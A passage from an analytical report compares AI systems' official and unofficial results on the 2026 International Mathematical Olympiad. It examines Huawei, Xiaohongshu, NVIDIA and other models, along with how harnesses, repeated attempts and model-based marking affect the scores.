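Much of the method behind NVIDIA's entry came from China. Moshkov and colleagues describe their search as inspired by DeepSeekMath-V2. It uses the same cycle of writing, checking and repairing proofs, but NVIDIA started with six times as many proofs as DeepSeek, checked each one fewer times and allowed fewer rounds. NVIDIA also added the mixture of checkpoints and the separate panel for finalists.

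NVIDIA also used DeepSeek's models for much of the training preparation. To make examples for the fine-tuned checkpoint, NVIDIA took 15,879 hard problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write several proofs of each. Proofs that fell short went through up to three rounds of repair. For the reinforcement learning, NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to judge which problems Nemotron could already solve some of the time. The reward also largely followed DeepSeek's design, but NVIDIA dropped the part that gives a model credit for assessing its own proof accurately.

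In NVIDIA's development tests, when the public release of Nemotron did all the writing and checking itself, it had an accepted proof for 5 of the 30 problems after one round and for 23 after eight, so the DeepSeek-style cycle accounted for most of its accepted proofs. The extra training added less. Counting the fallback proofs, the public release scored 162 points out of 210, the fine-tuned checkpoint 165 and the reinforcement-trained one 180. The full system scored 188, but it used more computing than the others.

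NVIDIA's 30 points partly reflect how well DeepSeek's published ideas work in an American model, so they are an imperfect measure of "American" mathematical AI. Chinese developers may well have borrowed from American work too. Neither Xiaohongshu nor Huawei has disclosed the training data behind its entry, so outsiders cannot tell whether American models helped produce it. NVIDIA has also released its checkpoints, data and code, which Chinese developers can build on.

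### Xiaohongshu's competition system

On the day the company announced its result, ITBear's *小红书大模型dots-note-3.0 IMO满分摘金* (2026) briefly described how dots-note-3.0 worked. The system took the problems in ordinary mathematical language, presumably from the same LaTeX files that NVIDIA received, without translating them into a formal language. The model then reasoned in prose, wrote and ran Python programs along the way, and repeatedly reviewed and criticized its own argument. According to Zimubang, the same model wrote the proofs and then assessed them with the help of tools.

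Xiaohongshu used much the same cycle as NVIDIA, with two differences. First, Xiaohongshu's model could run code, while NVIDIA's checkpoints could not. On a problem like the blackboard game, a Python program could play out thousands of random boards in seconds. That would not prove that the final number is always the same, but it would expose a false intermediate claim before the model built a proof on it. Second, Xiaohongshu seems to have relied on a single model to find its own mistakes, while NVIDIA found that a second, differently trained checkpoint caught errors that the first one missed. Running code may have partly made up for the lack of a second checker, since a calculation can fail even when the model does not spot its own error.

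The most specific detail concerns Problem 3, the game of cutting and sharing a stick, on which NVIDIA's entry earned one point. ITBear reports that the usual solution turns the game into a question about whether a network is connected. Dots-note-3.0 instead used induction, which proves the smallest case and then shows that each later case follows from earlier ones. Liu Hanzuo, who has won two gold medals at the China Mathematical Olympiad, called the proof correct and beautiful. Wang Qiantong, another gold medallist there, thought human contestants would be unlikely to take that approach. The official seven points are better evidence that the proof was correct, since the coverage quoting these remarks reads much like publicity, but the remarks do suggest that the system found its own approach.

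The result does not sufficiently support ITBear's further argument that working entirely in natural language shows a general ability to reason, which should carry over to other tasks. The company entered a special branch of its model inside purpose-built software, and either could have been tuned to olympiad proofs in ways that don't help elsewhere.

Xiaohongshu's dots studio connects the result with a broader interest in *self-critiquing*, or training a model to evaluate its own progress. Its main example is TEMPO, a training method for tasks that may take a model tens of hours. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with such tasks because the reward arrives only at the end, when it is hard to tell which of many steps deserved it. TEMPO divides the task into stages. At the end of each stage, the model stops acting, reasons about the situation, using tools if needed, and estimates how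 much reward it can still expect. Training can use that estimate to adjust the model before the task is over, and making the estimate gives the model practice at judging its own work.

Zimubang presents the IMO score as an early success for this approach. The connection is plausible because a model that judges its own unfinished work well should be better at repairing proofs, but it is not clear that the competition branch had any TEMPO training. As evidence for the method, dots studio offers results from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Van Weelie notes that the laboratory reports a score 31.5% above the model's starting point and 20.6% above a common alternative method, but only in a chart caption, without saying how many runs it made or how much they varied.

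Dots studio has not disclosed how many drafts the system wrote, how often it checked them, what made it stop or how much computing it used. Those details would show whether its 42 points came from a stronger model than NVIDIA's or from a more exhaustive search.

### The model released in August

On 14 August, dots studio released a model called dots3-note Preview under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. According to dots studio's download page, the model has 280 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. Each token passes through 8 of 256 specialised blocks, plus one block shared by all tokens. The model accepts text, images, video and audio, and can process up to 512,000 tokens at once.

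The August download includes neither the branch used for the Olympiad nor the harness around it. The two models are related, but dots studio has not explained how the branch differed, for instance whether it had extra training on proofs. The download page lists mathematical reasoning among the model's uses but does not mention the IMO. Testing the August model therefore cannot confirm or refute the July score, and calling it "the open model that scored 42" could be misleading.

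If the branch was the same size as the released model, a Chinese system with 16 billion active parameters beat an American one with 55 billion by 12 points. That would not show that the Chinese system was more efficient, because Xiaohongshu has not said how many drafts it wrote. The number of active parameters determines only how much compute each token takes, and a small model that writes ten times as many drafts can easily use more compute in total than a large one.

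A technical report might settle some of this. Dots studio promised one within a week of the release, and the download page listed it as "coming soon". The week had not yet run out on 17 August, when van Weelie said the report was still missing. Neither the report nor the competition branch appears to have been released since.

The chips used for the July run are also unknown. Dots studio's instructions for running the model released in August include an example with eight NVIDIA H100s. National Business Daily's *昇腾0Day适配小红书最新开源大模型dots3-note preview* (2026) reports that Huawei announced a day after the release that its Ascend machines could also run the model. Neither fact shows which chips Xiaohongshu used during the contest.

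### Huawei's agent

Zhong gives the fullest account of Huawei's system, though it is only three clauses long. Zhong divides the system into a part that turns a problem in ordinary language into a formal representation, a part that reasons over many steps and goes back to verify intermediate results, and a part that calls on outside tools for symbolic calculation and geometric drawing. Zhong gives no source, but the description fits Huawei's own emphasis on long reasoning, tool use and verification.

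"Formal representation" could mean only a list of variables, equations and conditions, which would help the system pass a problem to an algebra program. It could also mean a language such as Lean. A computer could then have checked every step before Huawei submitted anything, and the agent would have avoided the kind of error that NVIDIA's verifiers missed. Zhong's article doesn't mention Lean or any other proof checker, so the first reading is safer.

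Huawei told Zhong's publication that it was already trying out parts of the technology in education and scientific computing. But the agent was specialised for competitions, so the Celia assistant on Huawei phones may not be the same system that scored 42.

It is uncertain which model the agent used. Daily News' *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, a short item on a news aggregator, names openPangu 2.0 Pro, an open model that Huawei designed for its own Ascend chips. AI-Radar's *Huawei Launches openPangu 2.0* puts the Pro version at 505 billion parameters, with 18 billion active, and reports that Huawei began releasing the model's components on 30 June. That was about two weeks before the contest, so the timing would fit. Huawei would also have had good reason to use its own model and chips.

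Even so, Huawei does not seem to have confirmed either of them for the IMO. An aggregator could easily have combined news of the score with existing information about Huawei's latest model. Daily News also treats the result as proof that advanced AI can run entirely without NVIDIA's hardware. That conclusion would matter a great deal for the debate over American limits on chip exports, and it needs better support than this. Even if Huawei ran the agent on Ascend chips, the score would not show which chips it used to train the model.

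### What the three companies have disclosed

| | Xiaohongshu (42 points) | Huawei (42 points) | NVIDIA (30 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A branch of dots3-note Preview | Unconfirmed; Daily News names openPangu 2.0 Pro | Three checkpoints of Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Size of the competition model | Undisclosed; the related public model has 280 billion parameters, 16 billion active | Undisclosed | 550 billion parameters, 55 billion active |
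| Training data for proofs | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Published; DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the initial proofs |
| Tools | Python | Symbolic calculation and geometric drawing, according to Zhong | None |
| Checking | The model criticised its own proofs; number of checks undisclosed | Verification of intermediate results; method undisclosed | 16 unanimous judgments to accept a proof, 48 marks for each finalist |
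| Drafts per problem | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 384 in the first round, up to 192 in each later one |
| Computing | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 2.31 billion tokens and 4,800 GPU-hours |
| Chips | Undisclosed | Unconfirmed; Daily News names Ascend | NVIDIA GB200 |
| Public release | A related model, without the competition branch or harness | No known release of the agent | Checkpoints, training data, code and submitted proofs |
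| Technical report | Promised in August, apparently still unpublished | None known | Published |

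## Other models tested on the same six problems

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no known official score for 2026, but several people with access to their models tried them on the Olympiad problems once these were public. IMO graders did not mark any of these tests, and some were much more careful than others. The tests are still the best guide to how the strongest American models might have done in Shanghai.

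### An investor's test and Axiom's formal proofs

Deedy Das, a partner at the American venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, ran the unofficial test that AFP mentioned in its report on Huawei and Xiaohongshu. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), Das wrote on LinkedIn that four systems had scored 42 out of 42: one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic, Axiom Math's system, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3's score suggests that a Chinese model outside the official process could also solve the whole paper.

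InternetUA does not report who marked the solutions, how many attempts each system had or whether it could use tools, so the scores are hard to interpret. A score of 42 would mean far more if former contestants had read every line than if someone had only compared final answers.

Das's firm, Menlo Ventures, also had money in some of the companies tested. It led a $200 million investment in Axiom and took a seat on the company's board. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) reported in March that the deal valued Axiom at $1.6 billion. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic. These investments are a reason to look for other evidence about the American systems, but they don't cast much doubt on Kimi K3's score, since Menlo had little to gain from overstating a Chinese competitor's score.

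A computer had checked the proofs that Axiom posted by 17 July, so the company's result does not depend on Das's test. The remaining risk is in translating the problems into Lean. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement means the same as the original problem. This is fairly easy for an inequality. Problems 3 and 4 are games, so the translator has to define the legal moves and what it means for a player to guarantee a result, and a mistake could make the problem easier than the one the students faced.

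The proofs show that an American system could solve all six problems within about a day of the second exam. They are weaker evidence about general-purpose models, because Axiom builds its technology around formal proof.

### Cline's eight models

Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a more informative test. Cline, which makes a coding agent (a program that lets a language model carry out software tasks), wanted to find the cheapest way to reach a gold-medal score. It ran two American models and six Chinese ones. Each received the problem and an instruction to submit its strongest complete solution, and its only tool was the one for submitting it. Cline told the models not to use the internet and checked the records of their runs for browsing.

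Two American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, marked each proof from 0 to 7 without being told which model had written it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved differences between their marks. All three had a rubric and reference solutions.

| Model | Developer | Total | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Price of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 42 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | $3.23 |
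| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 41 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 35 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 30 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 30 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Xiaomi | 30 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 21 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | Alibaba | 16 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | $0.23 |

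The median student also scored 16. The two American models came first and second, clearly ahead of the best Chinese model. Chinese models were not always cheaper, since Kimi K3's best run cost about $1.90 more than GPT-5.6 Sol's and earned seven fewer points.

These totals are more generous than single-run scores because Cline ran every model several times and kept its best score on each problem. Suppose a model always solves four of the problems and solves each of the other two 70% of the time. It has a 49% chance of a perfect score in one run, but a 95% chance if it gets three runs and keeps its best score on each problem. The listed prices cover only the best run, so 12 cents would not reliably buy a score of 30.

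Cline's headline about a gold medal for DeepSeek also depends on how the judges gave partial credit. The three Chinese models with 30 points each earned 21 by completely solving Problems 1, 4 and 5, and got the other nine for unfinished work on Problems 2, 3 and 6. Official graders might have given that work far fewer points. The American and Swiss pages of the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* list 12 contestants, all of whom scored 0, 1 or 7 on Problems 2 and 6. If an unfinished solution to either problem was worth one point, the three models would drop to 25 or 26, in the silver range. One American student had very similar scores, with full marks on Problems 1, 4 and 5, four points on Problem 3 and one on Problem 6, and won a silver medal with 26 points.

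The marks of twelve students are too few to reconstruct a marking scheme, and perhaps none of the twelve wrote a script worth 3 or 4. But Moshkov and colleagues used models to judge NVIDIA's entry, and those also gave too many marks on Problem 6. The "gold" of the cheaper models is therefore doubtful. Kimi K3's is safer, because it would still have 30 points if its partial marks on Problems 2 and 6 fell to one each.

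### Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days after the second exam. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 42 on the IMO. This test is more convincing than Das's or Cline's because Anthropic asked for several independent solutions and had people check some of them.

The model worked without any harness or tools. Anthropic asked it for a rigorous, self-contained proof for each problem and limited each answer to 256,000 tokens, including its reasoning. It produced four independent solutions to each of the six problems. Its training data ended in May 2026 and it had no web access, so it could not look up solutions.

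Anthropic had a model write a rubric for each problem and checked the rubrics against published solutions. Three models then judged every proof separately, and a proof counted as correct only if all three accepted it. They accepted all 24. The human check is still important, because two of the judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, were Anthropic's own, and all three could have shared a blind spot of the kind that misled NVIDIA's system. Human experts marked the first solution to each problem and gave all six full marks. Anthropic had fixed that choice in advance, which is nearly as good as selecting solutions at random.

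The company says the experts used "the IMO rubric", but it describes only rubrics that the model wrote. It does not name the experts. This is weaker than official grading, but both the experts and the three judges would have had to miss any serious gap in the six proofs.

When an attempt ran out of tokens, Anthropic discarded it and tried again with the model set to think less. This happened for one of the 24 solutions. Students who run out of time don't get another try, and counting that solution as a failure would leave 23 successes out of 24.

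The test also used little computing. At the token limit, one full paper would take about 1.5 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 2.31 billion that NVIDIA's official entry generated for its 30 points. Token counts are a rough measure because models differ in size and in how they divide text. Opus 5 also reached full marks without software to compare drafts or repair mistakes. The official scores of Huawei and Xiaohongshu came from systems with tools and repeated checking, so they don't show whether either company's model could reach full marks without them.

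No Google model appears in these results. Cline and Anthropic both used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge, but neither tested it as a contestant. Google and OpenAI do not seem to have published their own 2026 scores. MathArena, an independent project that tests models on new mathematics competitions and whose results were useful in 2025, does not seem to have published any either. Outsiders have reported strong results for OpenAI's models, but there is little evidence of how well Google's newest models do on these problems.

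### Two scores for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 scored 42 in Das's test and 35 in Cline's. The seven points it lost in Cline's test were all on Problems 2 and 6.

Chance could explain the difference. If Kimi K3 can solve each of those two problems 60% of the time, it will solve both in 36% of single runs and neither in 16%, so two people could each run it once and get very different results. Bad luck is a less plausible explanation for Cline's score, because Cline kept the best of several attempts. With three independent attempts at each problem, the chance of missing both would fall below 1%. But Cline does not give the number of attempts, and it used some of them to find and fix faults in how its software handled the models' tool calls.

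The settings probably differed too. Cline warns that changes to the prompt, extra attempts and problems at the companies hosting open-weight models can all shift a score. Two hosts may allow the same model different amounts of time or output, so a proof that needs a long search could fail on one service and succeed on the other.

Differences in marking may explain the rest. Cline's judges gave Kimi K3's solution to Problem 2 four points. A more generous reader might accept the same proof as complete, and an IMO grader might give it one point. Neither tester is known to have had the official marking schemes, so neither score, 35 or 42, should be treated as a correction of the other.

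*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports a later experiment that avoids most of the problems with marking. It used Axiom's formal versions of the six problems, in which a solution earned either full credit or nothing. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all six, working inside a harness that took them through repeated sessions of solving, reviewing and verifying. The paper appeared in October, when solutions had been online for months, so the strength of the result depends on the precautions against looking them up.

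This makes Das's 42 more believable as a measure of what Kimi K3 can do under good conditions. Cline's 35 may be closer to what it does with little assistance, so it is probably the more relevant score for anyone choosing a model to use alone. Das's 42 is at least as relevant for a comparison with Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's entries, which also had harnesses.

### How little a perfect score distinguishes

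Even with perfect grading, a score of 42 would not show how strong a system is, because 42 is the highest possible score. When several systems reach the maximum, the test can't measure the differences between them, a problem known as a *ceiling effect*.

Take a system that has a 90% chance of solving any given problem, and suppose that success on one problem does not affect its chances on another. The probability of a perfect paper is

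0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

For a system with a 97% chance on each problem, it is

0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83.

The weaker system fails on 10% of problems and the stronger one on 3%, but the weaker system still gets a perfect score of 42 more than half the time. If someone had no idea which of the two they were testing and saw it score 42, their confidence that it was the stronger one should rise only from 50% to about 61%.

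Testing both systems on one paper reveals little about which is stronger. There is a 44% chance that both score a perfect 42 and tie, and a 9% chance that only the weaker one does, which would lead a reader to rank them the wrong way round. A conventional statistical test would need roughly 190 problems for each system, or more than 30 Olympiads, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

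Real problems aren't equally hard, so suppose instead that both systems always solve Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the weaker system has a 70% chance of solving each of Problems 3 and 6, it still averages 90% over the paper and has a 49% chance of a perfect score. If the stronger one has a 91% chance on each, it averages 97% and has an 83% chance of a perfect score. The result barely changes, but whether either system scores 42 now depends only on the two hard problems.

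Anthropic's 24 correct solutions are stronger evidence than a single perfect paper. Assume again that every problem is equally hard. A system with a 61% chance on each would still solve six out of six about one time in 20. To solve 24 out of 24 equally often, it would need an 88% chance on each, so Opus 5's average is unlikely to be much lower than that. But Opus 5 had only four tries at Problem 3, and a system that solves that problem less than half the time could succeed on all four by luck.

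The best American models rank differently in different tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point higher than Claude Fable 5 in Cline's results, but in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Fable 5 solved all six problems under two harnesses and GPT-5.6 Sol did not under at least one. Differences of a point or two at the top should therefore not count for much in a comparison between countries.

### Epoch AI's case against the IMO as a test

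The research group Epoch AI had complained a year earlier that the IMO was uninformative, though for a different reason. Its *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that Google's and OpenAI's gold-level scores were little evidence of progress, because the 2025 exam had no problems in the range of difficulty where progress would have been visible.

The argument relies on Evan Chen's difficulty ratings for olympiad problems, which rise in steps of five to a practical maximum of 50. *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) describes 25 as the lowest rating at which members of top teams could conceivably have difficulty. The first five problems of the 2025 IMO were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15. The sixth was rated 50, a rating that only two earlier IMO problems since 2000 had matched. Since Google's and OpenAI's systems had solved all but the sixth, their limit could have been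 anywhere between 25 and 50.

AI had already reached the lower part of that range. In May 2025 Google announced that a version of Gemini had solved a problem rated 30 from the United States olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. In MathArena's tests on the 2025 paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, solved the problem rated 25 and earned substantial credit on two others. However, it had four tries at each problem, and for each try it wrote 32 drafts and chose one through a knockout tournament that it judged itself.

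Epoch AI also looked at the proofs and found little that was new. The obvious approach worked on most of the five solved problems. In one of them, a condition held for every pair of positive whole numbers, so substituting well-chosen numbers, especially primes, revealed most of the solution. On Problem 1, the models needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that a person could see from a picture and explain in a sentence. Problem 6 required an unexpected answer as well as a long proof, and no model found even the answer.

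The systems' reliability did impress Epoch AI. With one submission per problem, the systems produced five proofs without a logical gap. This was evidence that a model could learn a standard of correctness that is hard to turn into a simple test. In a later analysis of competition results, Epoch AI again attributed the remaining gap on moderately difficult problems to reliability.

### Whether the argument holds for 2026

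The complaint about uneven difficulty does not apply to the 2026 problems. Chen's notes on them give no ratings, but the students' marks show a much more gradual increase in difficulty. Problems 2, 3 and 6 were hard, but the best students had a chance at each. Out of a possible 42 points per problem, the six Americans together earned 42, 42 and 38 on Problems 1, 4 and 5, and 28, 27 and 30 on Problems 2, 3 and 6. The Swiss team, which finished 38th, earned 36, 30 and 29 on the easier three and 16, 8 and 3 on the others, according to the IMO's figures.

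The same problems were hard for AI models. The three Chinese models that scored 30 in Cline's test solved only Problems 1, 4 and 5. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report*, the weaker models solved Problem 3 in none of their 18 runs. Scores in Cline's test ranged from 16 to 42, so the 2026 problems separated the models well, except near the top.

Some of it still yielded to the obvious approach. Problem 5 asks for every function *f* on the positive numbers for which

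√((*x*² + *f*(*y*)²)/2) ≥ (*f*(*x*) + *y*)/2 ≥ √(*x f*(*y*))

always holds. A natural thing to try is *x* = *f*(*y*), because the first and last expressions then both equal *f*(*y*). The middle one must equal it too, which turns the inequalities into an equation. There is more to do after that, but the main step comes from a routine substitution.

In Problem 3, the stick game, the first player marks the stick, and the second player then wants to cut it so that the pieces form equal pairs. The players will share each pair, so neither will gain much. The obvious strategy, which Chen lists as a common failed approach, is to work on the two longest pieces at each step, either halving the longest or cutting from it a piece equal to the second longest. In Chen's counterexample, a stick of length 31 has pieces of 12.80, 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09. Whichever choices the second player makes under this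 strategy, the first player finishes more than 1 ahead.

The second player can do far better by noticing that 6.42 + 4.34 + 2.09 = 12.85, which is almost the length of the longest piece. Four cuts are enough:

- cut 12.80 into 6.42, 4.34 and 2.04, which takes two cuts;
- cut 2.09 into 2.04 and 0.05;
- cut 5.35 in half.

Every piece now has a partner of equal length, except for the sliver of 0.05, so the first player wins by only that much.

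The full proof generalises this idea. With *n* marks, the first player creates *n* + 1 pieces, which can form 2ⁿ⁺¹ different groups, including the empty one. If the stick has length 1, each group has a total length between 0 and 1, so some two groups must differ by no more than 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). The second player can match these groups against each other as in the example. The counting is standard once a solver has thought of comparing whole groups of pieces, but nothing in the rules of the game suggests doing so. A solver also has to prove that the first player can always secure a lead of that size, by dividing the stick in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and so on.

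This gave AI a better chance to show its ability than most of the 2025 paper did. A model judge could also be too lenient here, because the failed strategy sounds reasonable and works on many sticks.

Epoch AI's other objection, that models were already performing at the required level, applies more strongly to the American developers. Before GPT-5.6 came out, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Fable 5 had solved 88% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced problems with computer-checkable answers. Proofs require more than correct answers, but full marks at a school olympiad were hardly surprising after that result.

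Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's perfect scores are good evidence of progress in China. A similar score from Anthropic or OpenAI would have been weak evidence of progress in the United States, because much more was already known about their systems. The best-documented Chinese proof-writing system before these two, DeepSeekMath-V2, had fallen short of a perfect score on the 2025 paper. Under official grading, Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's systems solved three problems that had troubled even strong national teams.

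The 12-point gap between the two Chinese entries and NVIDIA's is poor evidence of a Chinese lead, because it depends more on which American company entered than on what American models could do. By the end of July, the public could use at least three American models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, that had scored 41 or 42 in unofficial tests. Kimi K3 had matched them in Das's test but not in Cline's. The six Shanghai problems were too easy to show how far the two countries' leading models differ above that level.

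## Experiments on tools, repeated attempts and marking

Huawei and Xiaohongshu each earned their official scores with a model and a harness, the software around the model, and neither company has published a result for its model alone. Researchers have tested other models on olympiad problems with and without a harness, or in several harnesses. In some of these experiments, the harness alone raised a model's score from bronze to gold level, or put a Chinese model ahead of an American one that scores higher under the same conditions.

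### One model in several harnesses

AutoFyn, a harness from the company SignalPilot Labs, works on a problem in rounds. In each round, a coordinating agent sends other agents to explore approaches, plan a proof, write it and review it. The next round starts with only the written notes from earlier rounds, so failed attempts don't accumulate in the model's context. The software also searches for errors by calculation, for instance by testing a claimed bound on small and extreme cases. This search can show that a step is wrong by finding a counterexample, but it can't show that the step is right.

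AutoFyn's developers ran five models on the 2026 problems in three settings: the provider's web interface, the provider's own coding agent, and AutoFyn. A proof earned 7 only if the argument was complete, and 0 if any essential step lacked a proof. A leading model other than the one that had written the proof audited each run, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* gives these totals for the two agent settings:

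| Model | Developer | Provider's coding agent | AutoFyn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 40.0 | 42.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 28.0 | 34.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 23.3 | 29.7 | 6.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 20.7 | 32.0 | 11.3 |

The figures for the three weaker models are averages of three runs. All three scored below the gold boundary of 29 in their providers' agents and passed it in AutoFyn. GLM 5.2, the only Chinese model of the five, rose from bronze level to gold.

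A comparison of China and America based on GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 would depend heavily on these settings. Opus leads by 7.3 points when each model runs in its own provider's agent, and by 2.7 when both run in AutoFyn. If GLM runs in AutoFyn and Opus in its provider's agent, GLM leads by 4 points. The leading model can change even between matched comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 is 2.6 points ahead of GLM when each runs in its provider's agent, but 2.3 points behind when both run in AutoFyn.

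SignalPilot was testing its own product, and the results favour it. The company has archived the proofs, audits and records of the runs, so others can check the grades. The cause of the gains is harder to establish because the harnesses differed in running time, tools, access to information and number of agents. The report says, "We do not isolate what produces the difference." AutoFyn's advantage could come largely from working for longer. A companion study by Hasan, Dutta and Moon, *Beyond the model* (2026), covers the full set of grades and where the proofs failed.

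GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of two points seems to come from a single run in each setting, so it could easily be chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) warns about this problem with coding agents, citing a comparison in which an apparent harness effect of 8 points was hard to interpret because reruns of the same model in the same harness varied by nearly as much. The paper also found that the better harness for one model could be the worse one for another. GLM's gain is less likely to be chance because it is larger and rests on three runs per setting.

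A team from Tsinghua University, NVIDIA and several other institutions made a similar comparison with proofs in Lean. In their harness, HOA, one agent writes the proof and another reviews it without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The writing agent can also look up lemmas from problems the system has already solved. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* compares HOA with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the six IMO problems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with both. Kimi K3 solved four with Codex and six with HOA, GLM-5.3 solved two with Codex and four with HOA, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved four with both.

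The team also tried 50 undergraduate problems from PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam competition problems written in Lean. The results are provisional, but they show very clearly how a harness can hide or exaggerate a gap between models:

| Model | Problems solved with no harness | In Codex | In HOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 46 | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 4 | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
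| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 4 | 13 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads Kimi K3 by 2 problems with no harness, 42 with Codex and 3 with HOA. Every model scored close to zero with no harness, probably because a model cannot run Lean to find its mistakes and a single error in the code ruins a proof. Codex is OpenAI's own software and may suit OpenAI's model better than Moonshot's. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the maximum score with HOA, so its true lead there could be larger than 3. HOA also used more computing than the simpler settings. GLM and DeepSeek still scored low with HOA, which shows that even a good harness with plenty of time does not make all models equal.

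### Starting again and correcting mistakes

A harness can use extra computing to make fresh attempts or to repair old ones. Fresh attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds and there is a way to recognise a success. If the model never succeeds, more attempts of the same kind are useless, and only new information can help.

*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that gets this information from Lean. A model called the reasoner first solves the problem in prose. A second model translates the problem and the proposed answer into a formal statement, and a judge checks that the translation keeps the original meaning. A prover then turns the prose argument into a formal proof. If Lean rejects the proof, another judge decides whether the mathematics or the code is at fault. Faulty code goes back to the prover, while faulty mathematics goes back to the reasoner with the failed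 proof and Lean's error messages.

One example is a problem from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The task is to count the functions from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} onto itself that return every number to where it started after six applications. The reasoner misread six applications as seven. Since 7 is prime and six numbers cannot form a cycle of length 7, it concluded that only the function that leaves every number in place would work, and answered 1. The formal statement still had the correct six, so the proof about seven failed. The judge attributed the failure to the mathematics, and the reasoner's next attempt gave the right answer, 396.

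On the IMO 2026 problems, the reasoner was K2-Horizon-7B, a small model (7 billion parameters) from a university in Abu Dhabi. It solved all six after an average of 5.7 mathematical corrections per problem. With 8 to 16 independent attempts and no feedback, the system could verify a solution to only one problem. Feedback therefore seems to have mattered more than repetition, but the two methods did not have the same amount of computing available. The correcting system could call the reasoner up to 32 times and make up to 4,096 attempts to prove each accepted statement.

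The system as a whole was also much larger than 7 billion parameters. The prover had 119 billion, and a version of K2-Horizon with 375 billion checked whether the prose solutions matched the formal ones. The judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had scored 30 in Cline's test. Leang and colleagues told the prover to follow the reasoner's mathematics without improving it, but the reasoner saw the prover's failed attempts and may have picked up ideas from them. Memorisation is also possible, because solutions were online by then and the team's test with reworded problems covered only the AIME. Still, the result shows that a system with a perfect score may have a reasoner far weaker than the strongest available.

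A Chinese experiment isolates the effect of repair more cleanly. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes SU-01, a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities. The researchers started with a model that was already good at science problems and trained it on about 338,000 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, including examples of checking and repairing proofs. Each training pass began with the examples the model predicted least well.

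The team then trained the model with 200 steps of reinforcement learning. At first, the model earned rewards for correct final answers. Later, the team used DeepSeekMath-V2 to check whether the whole proof was valid, and turned failed proofs into new exercises in which the model had to find and fix the error. The team also saved rare successes on hard problems so that the model could learn from them more than once.

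When SU-01 answered directly, it reached bronze level on both IMO 2025 and the 2026 United States olympiad. When it checked and revised its own proofs in a loop like Huang and Yang's, it scored 35 on each. That score equalled the gold boundary at the IMO. At the American contest, it was 10 points above the gold boundary and matched the highest reported human score among 340 competitors. On IMO-ProofBench, a separate set of proof problems, the loop raised SU-01's score from 57.6% to 70.2%.

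The IMO problems had been public for about ten months, although the team screened its training data for contaminated problems. Prior exposure would be a poor explanation for the gain, because the weights were identical with and without the loop. Xiaohongshu's system also checked and revised its own proofs, so SU-01 is probably the best available guide to how much that might have helped. If the effect was similar, dots-note-3.0 on its own could have scored far below 42. But Claude Opus 5 needed no such help in Anthropic's test, and nothing published shows whether dots-note-3.0 is more like Claude Opus 5 or SU-01.

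### How well models mark proofs

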